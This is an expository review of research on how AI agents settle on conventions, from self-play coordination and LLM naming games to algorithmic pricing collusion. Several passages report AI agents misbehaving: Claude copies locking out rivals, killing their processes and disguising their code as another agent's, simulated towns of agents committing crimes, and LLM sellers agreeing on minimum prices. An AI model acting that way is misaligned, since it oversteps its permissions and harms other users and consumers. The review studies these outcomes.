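Recent papers still treat self-play's difficulty with strangers as unsolved. One response is to train agents with a varied population of partners, but Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that such training often does not generalise reliably. They vary the environment by blocking some of its states, which exposes agents to many kinds of imperfect partner, and report good results with both people and programs. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI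 Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied environments.

Other researchers try to make separate runs arrive at the same strategy. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that a large enough bonus for randomness leads a basic form of policy gradient to the same joint strategy from every starting point, so cross-play scores equal self-play scores. The randomness lowers scores, but making agents always take their most likely action after training often recovered the loss. In the protocol game, agents that use A 79% of the time would then always use A. This would not help in the symbol game, because both symbols would remain equally likely. The paper reports the best cross-play scores between seeds in Hanabi up to that time.

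Agents may also coordinate through information available during the game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses cases like the symbol game, where Other-Play gives agents nothing to coordinate on. Its agents observe what their partners attend to and use that to reach a shared choice.

Most tests of these methods pair agents trained with the same code and different seeds, although separate developers would write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, examined whether this matters for Other-Play in Yokai, a test environment proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They trained 176 agents using 22 versions of the code and discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. Low cross-play scores from those agents could have reflected incompetence instead of incompatible conventions.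 Among the rest, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

Wolski and colleagues tested only one game, and all their agents used the same coordination method. Real developers may not have agreed on one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a broader form of cross-play that pairs agents trained with different algorithms. This is closer to what two companies' agents would face if their developers had never communicated.

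## Conventions and conflicts among language-model agents

Agents built on language models can settle on a convention without further training. Their weights stay the same, and only the record of past exchanges in each agent's prompt changes. An experimenter can therefore clear the records, restart the same population and see whether it reaches the same convention. A rival explanation is that a population of copies of one model may reach a convention because their shared training already made each copy favour it, regardless of their exchanges.

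### A game of matching names

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had copies of one model play a naming game. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a "name", a single letter, from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points and lists its last five exchanges, with both players' choices and the points they earned. It does not mention that the agent belongs to a group or that its partner changes.

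It is an equilibrium for all the agents to use the same letter, whichever letter that is, and all these equilibria have the same payoff. The scoring rewards matches between two agents but gives no extra reward for agreement across the group.

In the standard setup, 24 agents chose among ten letters. The researchers tested three models from Meta (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four. Populations of every model came to use a single letter, and all but those of Llama 2 did so within 15 rounds, where a round is long enough for each agent to play at least once on average. Llama 3 populations also converged when there were 200 agents, and when there were 26 letters to choose from.

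Some letters won far more often than others, whereas interchangeable letters should win about equally often. The favourites also differed between models. With the full alphabet, the population settled on A because new agents overwhelmingly chose it. With ten letters that did not include A, individual Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference at the start, yet their populations favoured particular letters.

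### How a preference appears after two exchanges

To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. No model showed a significant preference when an agent had an empty record, but most populations settled on M:

| Model | Single agents whose first choice was M | Populations that settled on M | Populations that settled on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
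| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |

The researchers traced the preference in Llama 3.1 one exchange at a time. After the first exchange, an agent that matched its partner almost always repeats its letter, and an agent that failed to match almost always switches to its partner's letter. Averaged over the four possible records, the agent chooses M 48.7% of the time, still not significantly different from an even split.

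The preference appears in the third exchange. An agent that played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, chooses M with probability 84.8%. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the mirror-image record, having played Q and then M and failed both times, would choose Q with the same probability, but it does so only 45.1% of the time. The eight most likely records form four such mirror-image pairs. The model's responses favour M in every pair, though by one percentage point or less in two of them. Averaged over all eight records, the probability of choosing M in this exchange is 56.3%.

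Interaction amplifies this small lead. As more agents play M, their partners see it and match on it more often. Agents repeat a letter after matching on it, so M spreads until the whole population uses it.

A test that asks new agents for a letter 10,000 times covers only agents with an empty record, so it misses a preference that depends on having failed twice. An engineer could still find this preference without running a population, by giving a single agent invented records and then swapping the letters. Every copy of the model has the preference, and interaction only creates the conditions in which it affects the choice. A shared bias therefore explains the 40 identical results for Llama 3.1 better than path dependence does.

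Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that such behaviour cannot be distinguished from data leakage, since the models' training text may have included similar experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that contamination is a serious problem for this kind of work but denies that it explains the main results. The researchers had already repeated the experiment with reworded prompts and with random six-character strings as names, and populations still favoured one string over the other. Leakage might explain why the agents know how to play such a game, but it does not explain a preference between random strings well.

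### When chance decides

The Claude populations are a better example of equilibrium selection. The same model, prompt and rewards led to M in 26 runs and Q in 14. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so these results are compatible with no shared preference. Llama 3 populations also split, 24 to 16, when the letters were F and J, although the same model had always chosen M over Q. Neither letter was worse than the other, so selection involved no loss in these cases.

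Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that the role of chance depends on population size. They measured how likely each of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, was to choose each of two words for every possible record, and stored the results so that they could simulate large populations without calling the model at every step. They used socially sensitive words, such as "her" and "his", to study bias.

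When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", populations settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs at the smallest of the four population sizes shown and in all runs at the largest. For each model and word pair, populations that could reach agreement settled on the same word in every run once they were large enough. The size required ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents.

As in the protocol game, chance matters less as the population grows. The first choices of 10,000 agents divide in nearly the same proportions every time, so each run follows almost the same path. Repeated runs of a 24-agent pilot may therefore produce both conventions, even if a deployment with thousands of agents would always produce the same one.

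The favoured word was also hard to predict by testing agents alone. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Two models' populations settled on "her" and two others' on "his", although all four models had nearly identical tendencies when tested alone. Replacing one model with another may therefore change the convention even if both pass the same individual test.

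### Overturning a convention

A population that always reaches M from empty records may still be able to stay on Q. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this by filling every agent's record with successful matches on one letter, then adding committed agents that always played the other. These are the smallest committed groups that changed the convention:

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
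| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none needed |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Flint Ashery and colleagues describe the range as 2% to 67%, but the 2% is for Llama 3 leaving the letter it disfavours, while the 67% is for Llama 2 leaving the letter it favours. The Llama 3 tests also used a larger population, a memory of three exchanges instead of five, and only three runs. For the other models, the committed agents had 30 rounds to succeed, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time.

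Llama 3 populations that started on Q stayed there unless a committed agent was introduced, but none of the 40 populations that started with empty records reached Q. Both letters are stable outcomes for this model, and repeating the experiment with empty records would have revealed only one of them. Llama 3.1 populations left Q even without committed agents. All-Q is an equilibrium of the game for them too, but they do not follow the payoffs closely enough to stay there. Equilibrium selection therefore cannot explain why Llama 3.1 uses M, because Q was never a stable alternative for that model.

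In a similar experiment with people, published in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Claude's 21% is close to that figure, but thresholds vary too much across models and letters to justify applying the human threshold to AI agents. Theoretical models of such minorities, which Flint Ashery and colleagues also review, give thresholds between 10% and 40%.

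### Agreement among 1,000 agents

In August 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reported on an experiment in which large groups of agents came to agree on a meaningless choice. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (2026) identifies the source as a paper in Science Advances by Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia. The three had described the experiment in a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024).

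Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions. The program repeatedly picks an agent, shows it everyone else's current opinion and asks it to choose again. The agents have no memory and receive no reward. If m is the lead of the first opinion, meaning its share minus the other's, the probability that an agent chooses it is approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. An agent chooses that opinion with probability 0.69 if β = 2, so the majority grows, but with probability 0.55 if β = 0.5, so the majority shrinks. A majority can sustain itself only if β is above 1. For the group to reach full agreement in a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

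For most models, β falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes impractical beyond a certain size. The preprint puts this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. In its tests, agents always followed a 75% to 25% majority, whatever the group size, but had more trouble detecting a narrow majority in a long list.

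The evidence for 1,000 agents in the preprint is limited. Its average times to agreement include only one GPT-4 Turbo run of that size. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia infer from a β well above the threshold that 1,000 agents can coordinate. The experiment is also only loosely related to equilibrium selection. Without payoffs there are no best responses, so agreement is a stable outcome but not an equilibrium. The formula assumes that the agents have no preference between the opinions, in which case the winning opinion must depend on the early history.

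### Conformity and shared bias in one formula

Real opinions are rarely so neutral. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social. They added a term h for the bias that all copies of a model share:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

A bias of h = 0.2 affects an agent as much as a lead of 20 percentage points would. If the bias is large compared with the majority force, every population ends up with the favoured opinion. If it is small enough, a population can also remain on the disfavoured one. The dividing line is

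h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With β = 2, two stable outcomes exist as long as the bias is below about 0.27 in either direction. History can affect where the population settles only below this line.

Fifty copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly divided, every run moved towards self-identification. When 35 of the 50 started on biological sex classification, some runs ended on each option, and when 45 did, nearly all runs stayed there. With renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always moved to renewables. Llama 3.1 8B always moved to self-identification on the first pair, so the outcome depends on both the model and the topic.

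The researchers also added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a population of 50 ordinary ones, waited for the population to shift, and then removed the added agents. On the gender question, the population kept its new opinion. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. None of the agents remembered earlier rounds, so the lasting change was in the opinions they showed one another.

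More than 60% of the opinion pairs allowed two stable outcomes for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. When the researchers began runs with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion, the theory also predicted well which populations would stay where they started.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call these outcomes "misaligned" because they contradict the opinion that the same agents reach when they start evenly split. The term refers to the model's own preference, which may differ from what its designers want. The agents were only asked which opinion they supported, so no outcome was correct or incorrect. Still, this experiment separates history from shared bias more clearly than the other studies here, because the researchers varied the starting point and estimated the bias for the same model and question.

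### Teams that keep losing points

The *DICE* paper argues that teams of language models lose points because they lack a rule for choosing among conventions. Xie and colleagues prove that if a learning procedure keeps selecting the worse of two equilibria with at least some fixed probability, the total loss grows in proportion to time. In the protocol game, a 30% chance of all-B in each iteration would produce an average loss of 1.2 units per exchange. The proof assumes the repeated bad choices, so it does not show that language models make them.

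Xie and colleagues tested the idea in a text version of Hanabi with two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The models' weights stayed fixed, and training changed only an added component that chose high-level actions and controlled how the models generated text. Over five seeds, learning without an entropy bonus never settled, which the researchers interpret as switching between equilibria. Agents that debated for three rounds before each move did settle, but they still randomised heavily and scored about 0.14 below the reference on the paper's measure of welfare. With the entropy bonus, the shortfall shrank towards zero.

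These results show a persistent loss, but they do not show a team staying in one inferior equilibrium. Without the bonus, the agents behaved more like the learners described earlier that never settle. The debating agents did settle, but neither a low score nor random play establishes that each agent's strategy was a best response to the other's.

### Three agents with contradictory instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a conflict among agents with practical tasks. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a shared Python program in a different language. Each started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model.

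The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some episodes never settled. Anthropic classed the rest as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all agreed on a solution.

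Episodes with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The task was the same for every model, so this contrast mainly reflects differences in training. Episodes with the same older model also ended in different ways, which must have another cause, such as the order of events or the random sampling of text, so earlier events in an episode probably affected how it ended.

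The experiment is still not a clear case of equilibrium selection, because the program could end up in only one of the three languages, so at least two agents had to fail at their tasks. If a single company had issued the instructions, it would have specified the task badly. If the instructions came from three users with equal authority, the agents faced a bargaining problem with several possible settlements. Some Mythos 5 agents treated it that way and held a performance contest between the languages, after which the agents whose languages lost gave up their tasks.

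A settlement imposed by force also lasts for a different reason than a convention does. Agents on protocol B stay with it because switching alone would leave them worse off, whereas a locked-out agent may want to continue but no longer has access. In some episodes with Mythos models, the agent that had locked out the others later undid the lockout, and all three agreed to a truce.

A version with compatible objectives would address the question more directly. If all three agents had to move the program to the same language, and any of the three languages were acceptable, each language would be a workable convention. The instructions would then not explain any conflict between the agents.

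### Copies that defect together

Anthropic also reports that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could communicate but all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Lasting defection is one equilibrium of the repeated game, and lasting cooperation can be another if the agents are patient enough, so equilibrium selection is a possible explanation.

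Anthropic offers a different explanation, that copies of a model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently named a code branch "mvp-game-loop". Such similarity can explain why the agents made the same choice, but not why they chose to defect, since identical agents could equally well have all cooperated.

Anthropic describes the game in one sentence and does not give the payoffs, the number of rounds or the number of runs. If the agents knew which round was last and each maximised its own payoff, the only equilibrium would be to defect in every round. Each would gain by defecting in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If the game had no known end and some runs led to cooperation, path dependence would be more plausible. If every run ended in defection,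 a shared habit would be hard to rule out.

### One town per model

Emergence, a company that builds AI agents, published a larger comparison in 2026. Emergence ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten agents in each, according to the business news site Verdict. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. All five had the same starting conditions and rules, which banned theft, violence and arson.

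Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a form of democracy without any recorded violence. Those based on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 crimes, and all ten were dead within four days. The Gemini 3 Flash town had an elaborate constitution but also had 111 arsons. The company concluded that the models behave very differently under identical rules, and its chief executive argued that safeguards inside a model are not enough.

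Verdict mentions one town for each model and no repeat runs, so the differences could come from the models' training, from chance events early in each town, or from both. Even if the models did not differ, and each produced a peaceful town half the time and a violent one otherwise, four single-model towns would include at least one of each kind in seven cases out of eight.

Claude agents stole and intimidated others in the mixed town, although they had followed the rules in their own town. They may have been responding to neighbours that broke the rules, or chance events early in the run may have led to this behaviour. To tell which, Emergence would have to run both towns several times and compare how much outcomes vary between runs of the same town with how much they differ between the two towns.

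## Pricing algorithms and the dispute over what they learn

Many online sellers use software that sets prices to maximize their profit. This objective suits the sellers, but their customers pay more if competing programs settle on high prices. In simulations, programs that learn only from their own profits often end up charging well above the competitive price, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

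When pricing algorithms settle on high prices, it looks like equilibrium selection, because repeated competition can have equilibria with high prices as well as low ones. But researchers disagree about whether the algorithms reach one of those equilibria or stop learning before they discover that a lower price would earn them more.

### Two sellers and a table of estimates

Most of this research uses Bertrand competition, a model in which firms choose their prices at the same time and customers respond. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, mainly studied two firms that sell similar but not identical products, each costing 1 per unit to supply. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm's share of potential customers is

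q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

and its profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm.

If the firms compete only once, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, and each firm earns 0.223. Their combined profit is highest at the monopoly price, about 1.92, where each earns 0.337. But if one firm cut its price to 1.66, it would earn 0.412 and its rival 0.201, so the monopoly price is not an equilibrium of a single round.

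When the firms compete repeatedly and remember past prices, high prices can be an equilibrium, by the folk theorem. For example, if any price cut led to permanent competition at 1.47, firms would not profit from cutting as long as the discount factor γ was above about 0.4, and Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.95.

Each firm's agent is a Q-learner that chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It remembers both firms' prices from the previous period, so it can find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 different states. For each state it keeps 15 estimates, one for the total future profit from each price, which makes a table of 3,375 entries. After the agent charges price a in state s, earns a profit π and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

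new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + γ × the highest estimate in s′].

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment. The agents first chose prices at random, then gradually shifted to whichever price had the highest estimate. Training stopped once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, with 1,000 sessions for each. Average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Sessions with the same settings ended differently. In the main experiment, both firms settled on the same constant price in little more than a quarter of sessions. In the others, they charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle.

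### The forced price cut

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain through rewards and punishments. Each firm keeps its price high as long as its rival does, and punishes undercutting with a price war. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that their agents had learned to punish.

Calvano and colleagues first removed the conditions that make punishment possible or worthwhile. Agents without memory cannot respond to a price cut, and agents that care only about current profit have no reason to avoid a later price war. Both kinds priced close to the competitive level. Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the average profit gain from over 80% to 16%. They concluded that patient agents with memory must have learned something more sophisticated.

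Calvano and colleagues then took pairs of agents that had settled on high prices and forced one to undercut the other for a single period. The rival responded by lowering its price, and both prices then rose back to their earlier levels. The researchers interpreted this as a learned punishment of limited length, followed by a return to cooperation.

They also checked whether each agent's strategy was a best response to the other's at the prices the pair actually charged. In the main experiment, both strategies were best responses in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from falling short of a best response was only 0.2%. If that is right, the agents usually reach an equilibrium or come very close to one, and chance events in training help determine which.

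### How agents can miss a profitable cut

The competing explanation is based on how a Q-learner updates only its value estimate for the price it just charged. If it underestimates the value of undercutting early in training, while its rival is still choosing prices at random, that estimate won't change until it tries the same cut again in the same state.

Suppose two agents without memory choose between a high and a low price, and the low price earns more whatever the rival does. While both charge the low price, their estimates of its profit fall towards the modest amount it earns. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because neither is charging it. If the low-price estimates drop below the high-price estimates, both agents switch to the high price at about the same time and earn more. When they later experiment with the low price, they learn that undercutting is profitable, so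 they return to the low price, and the process can repeat.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza studied this mechanism and called it spontaneous coupling. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues note in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) that it requires limited random exploration. With more exploration, the agents learn to keep charging the low price.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices even among agents that had no memory or cared only about current profit. Such agents can't sustain high prices through punishment, so their prices must have another cause. When agents that cared only about current profit also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin likewise attributed apparent collusion to poor exploration. In separate theoretical work, Lambin argues that high prices arise because the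 agents learn at the same time, and that the apparent punishments are spurious.

Other critics questioned the forced price cut as a test. Epivent and Lambin found that the same price war followed when an agent raised its price. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies can produce the whole pattern, including an unprofitable cut, without being an equilibrium or a punishment scheme. They argued that a proper test has to check every possible deviation by one agent. They ran this check for a market with two prices, but with 15 prices there are too many strategies to list.

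Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that a failure to explore can keep prices high permanently. In their simplest case, each firm's algorithm starts with an estimate of zero for every price and chooses prices with higher estimates more often. If all the firms happen to begin with the same high price, its estimate rises above zero while the others stay there, so the firms become more likely to choose it again. If they choose it in every period until exploration ends, no firm learns what a cut would earn, and they all charge the high price from then on.

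The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance events during exploration determine which price becomes permanent. The sequence in the proof becomes less likely as exploration gets longer, so the proof shows that agents can get stuck this way but not how often they do. Chica and colleagues also describe conditions under which learning produces grim trigger, so they don't claim that every high price comes from missed opportunities.

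### Genuine or spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 by distinguishing genuine collusion, which punishment sustains, from spurious collusion, in which agents miss opportunities to earn more. They accepted that both occur and argued that the method of exploration determines which one appears.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had used optimistic initialisation, which sets every estimate above its true value at the start. When an agent tries a price, the estimate for that price falls, so the agent switches to an untried price or one with a higher estimate. This continues until the estimates match the profits the agent receives. The 2020 experiment had instead used neutral starting estimates and random exploration.

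To compare optimistic initialisation with random exploration, Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms with identical products, a cost of 1 and customers who would pay up to 2. Agents without memory settled well above cost under optimistic initialisation, but under random exploration they almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents with memory and random exploration also priced competitively when they placed little weight on future profits, but earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when they placed enough weight on them. These agents sustained high prices by punishing a rival that undercut them, whereas the agents under optimistic initialisation did not punish undercutting.

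This is a good answer to Asker and colleagues, whose result depends on a kind of exploration that the 2020 experiment did not use. It is less convincing as evidence that the 2020 agents had learned to punish. An agent without memory has 15 estimates to learn and one with memory has 3,375, so random exploration may be enough for the first but too little for the second. Changing γ also changes the effective speed of learning as well as patience, as Calvano and colleagues themselves noted in 2020.

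They still considered the collusion genuine despite the finding that agents punish price increases, because grim trigger does this too. But they found it puzzling that agents would learn such a rule by trial and error.

### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reported a larger set of tests on the same market. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods each, then froze the agents' tables so the tests could not change what the agents had learned. Their collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775.

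The forced price cut gave the same result as in 2020. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006, after about five periods on average. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%. On average, the agent gained 0.035 in the period when it undercut and lost 0.208 afterwards, with later losses discounted.

But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also responded by cutting its price in 960 pairs. To see why prices returned, they traced the prices the frozen tables would set from every state. Two fixed tables send each of the 225 price combinations to exactly one next combination, so prices must eventually become constant or enter a cycle. In 914 pairs, all 225 combinations led to the same constant prices or the same cycle, so prices would return after any disturbance. Even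 when the tables held random numbers, prices returned in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs, though they took almost three times as long as in trained pairs.

These results weaken the evidence for punishment but do not rule it out, because a strategy that punished a price cut for a few periods and then forgave it would also bring prices back from every state. The more important question is whether an agent could have earned more by changing its strategy.

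Lopes de Moraes and De Losso answered this by freezing one agent at a time and calculating the best strategy against it. Once the rival's table is fixed, a standard method called dynamic programming can find the most profitable price in each of the 225 states, taking all later reactions into account. Switching to the best strategy increased an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and only one of the 1,024 pairs was in equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could gain by deviating.

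### Why one cut can fail when a better strategy exists

An agent can lose money from a single forced price cut and still have a profitable alternative, because it returns to its previously learned strategy after the cut. Suppose two agents each earn 10 per period when both charge a high price. If one agent charges less while its rival's price is high, it earns 12 at a medium price and 14 at a low price. If both charge the low price, each earns 6. The rival keeps its price high in response to a medium price, but responds to a low price with three periods of low prices.

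If the agent is forced to charge the medium price once, it enters a state it has hardly ever been in, where its table happens to recommend the low price. It earns 12, then 14, then 6 in each of the three periods of the price war, before both agents return to the high price. Its total over the five periods is 44, compared with 50 if it had not deviated. If it had kept charging the medium price, it would have earned 12 in every period, 20% more than it earned before deviating.

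The same point may explain why Calvano and colleagues found an equilibrium in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the 2020 check as testing whether an agent would gain by changing its price now and then following its old strategy. In the example, the agent wouldn't gain, even though it isn't playing a best response. Calvano and colleagues write that they solved a system of linear equations. This fits the interpretation, because the equations would be non-linear if they allowed for the best choice in every later period.

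Differences in training might also matter. The audit trained every pair for a fixed time and restarted it from a random state every 10,000 periods, whereas the original sessions ran without restarts until the agents' strategies stopped changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs by the original method and found an average gain of 10.4% from the best deviation. The gain is still large, but the sample is small, and more careful training might reduce it further.

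### Tests with other partners

The audit also paired trained agents with an opponent that played grim trigger, starting from a high price. 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods and set off a permanent price war. This suggests they had no general understanding of punishment. It is weaker evidence about how they responded to their original partners, because an agent can respond well to one opponent and badly to another. The table was large enough to hold a punishment rule, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built two by hand in tables of the same size, and both worked as intended.

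Pairing agents from different training runs cut the average collusion index from 0.669 to 0.134. The index fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Hanabi teams fail in the same way in cross-play. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar drop in 2020 when they exchanged partners and let learning continue. Profit gains fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

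Re-matching shows that the high prices depend on a particular pair of agents, but it doesn't show whether that pair was in equilibrium. Two agents with different punishment schemes could also misread each other's prices and start a price war.

Increasing the number of prices in the grid from 15 to 200 reduced the collusion index from 0.64 to 0.23. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that the same amount of exploration has to cover many more states, so pairs of agents gain less of the shared experience that supports high prices. Poor exploration can keep prices high by preventing agents from discovering a profitable cut, but it can also prevent them from settling on a high price.

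### A stable outcome that is not an equilibrium

High prices can last even when a different strategy would earn more, because the agents stop exploring. Each agent keeps charging the price with the highest estimated return, which keeps that estimate accurate, but it no longer updates its estimates for other prices. If its estimate for a profitable price cut is too low, the agent never tries the cut and so never corrects the estimate. The high price is then a stable outcome of learning, although it is not an equilibrium.

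In a self-confirming equilibrium, a related situation that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named in 1993, each player has correct beliefs about what happens during play but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest this interpretation of their pairs but do not present it as a proven result.

In the all-B population of the protocol game, by contrast, an agent's low estimate for protocol A is correct, because its partners could not read A. More exploration by that agent alone would only confirm the estimate. A pricing agent in one of the audited pairs could do better by itself if it explored enough, or if an engineer calculated the best response to its rival.

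In its strict form, equilibrium selection therefore does not explain these high prices, because almost none of the pairs of agents were in equilibrium. Allowing for small mistakes does not change this, since an average gain of 17.5% is not small.

A broader version of the explanation is still possible, in which several prices are stable under the agents' learning rule and the agents' history decides which one they reach. Chica and colleagues prove this for their model, and the variation between sessions in the 2020 experiment is consistent with it. But an engineer can't find these prices by listing the market's equilibria, because which prices are stable depends on the learning rule and on when exploration stops, as well as on the profits.

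The distinction also matters for attempts to lower prices. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, reduce an agent's reward when its behaviour depends on whether its rival has defected. They describe the punishment reading as a modelling assumption, not an established fact. Their method substantially reduced collusion, but it also steers agents towards the competitive price during learning, so the result doesn't confirm the assumption.

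If high prices depend on a particular pair of agents, replacing or retraining one agent should disrupt those prices. The audit supports this for frozen agents. The partial recovery that Calvano and colleagues saw suggests the disruption may not last when agents keep learning.

### When firms choose their own algorithms

Researchers usually give both agents the same algorithm with the same settings, whereas competing firms would choose their own. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) models two firms that each choose how much their memoryless Q-learner explores. Conjeaud proves that whenever both choices are best responses to each other, both firms earn more than they would in competition. In his simulations, the firms tend to explore more than would be best for them jointly, which weakens collusion but does not end it, because an agent that explores more learns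 sooner to undercut a cooperative rival.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, let each designer choose the learning rate and the discount factor as well. They simulated a million combinations of settings and found only one equilibrium between the designers, in which prices were noisy and slightly above the competitive level. Some combinations were highly collusive, but in each of these at least one designer could have gained by choosing different settings. Carissimo and colleagues therefore argue that strong collusion requires the designers to coordinate. They counted profits throughout 40,000 rounds of learning, whereas Conjeaud counted only long-run profits, so exploration was more costly for their designers.

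Both studies add a second game, between the people who configure the agents. The settings they choose can be in equilibrium in that game even if the agents' prices are not in equilibrium in the market. This is clearest in Conjeaud's model, where the agents have no memory and so cannot support high prices through punishment.

In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) tested several bandit algorithms, which learn from the profit at the price they charged and need no model of the market. Most converged to the equilibrium price or close to it. High prices lasted only when a small number of sellers all used Q-learning or the same version of UCB, an algorithm that favours prices whose profits are still uncertain. When sellers used different algorithms, prices soon fell to the competitive level, even if one of them used UCB. Bichler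 and colleagues also note that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing software.

### Sellers based on language models

A language model can begin with knowledge of markets that a Q-learner has to acquire by trial and error. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents based on large language models reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went. If two populations of such agents behave differently, an engineer should therefore compare their prompts before attributing the difference to chance events in the market.

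In August 2026, Anthropic described a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale price and each had the objective of maximising its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents with the channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

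The messages show that these agents reached high prices by agreement, so there is no need to infer a hidden punishment scheme from their behaviour. Whether the agreement was an equilibrium remains unclear from the messages, because that depends on what the others would have done if one agent had broken it. Anthropic reports no test in which an agent undercut the rest.

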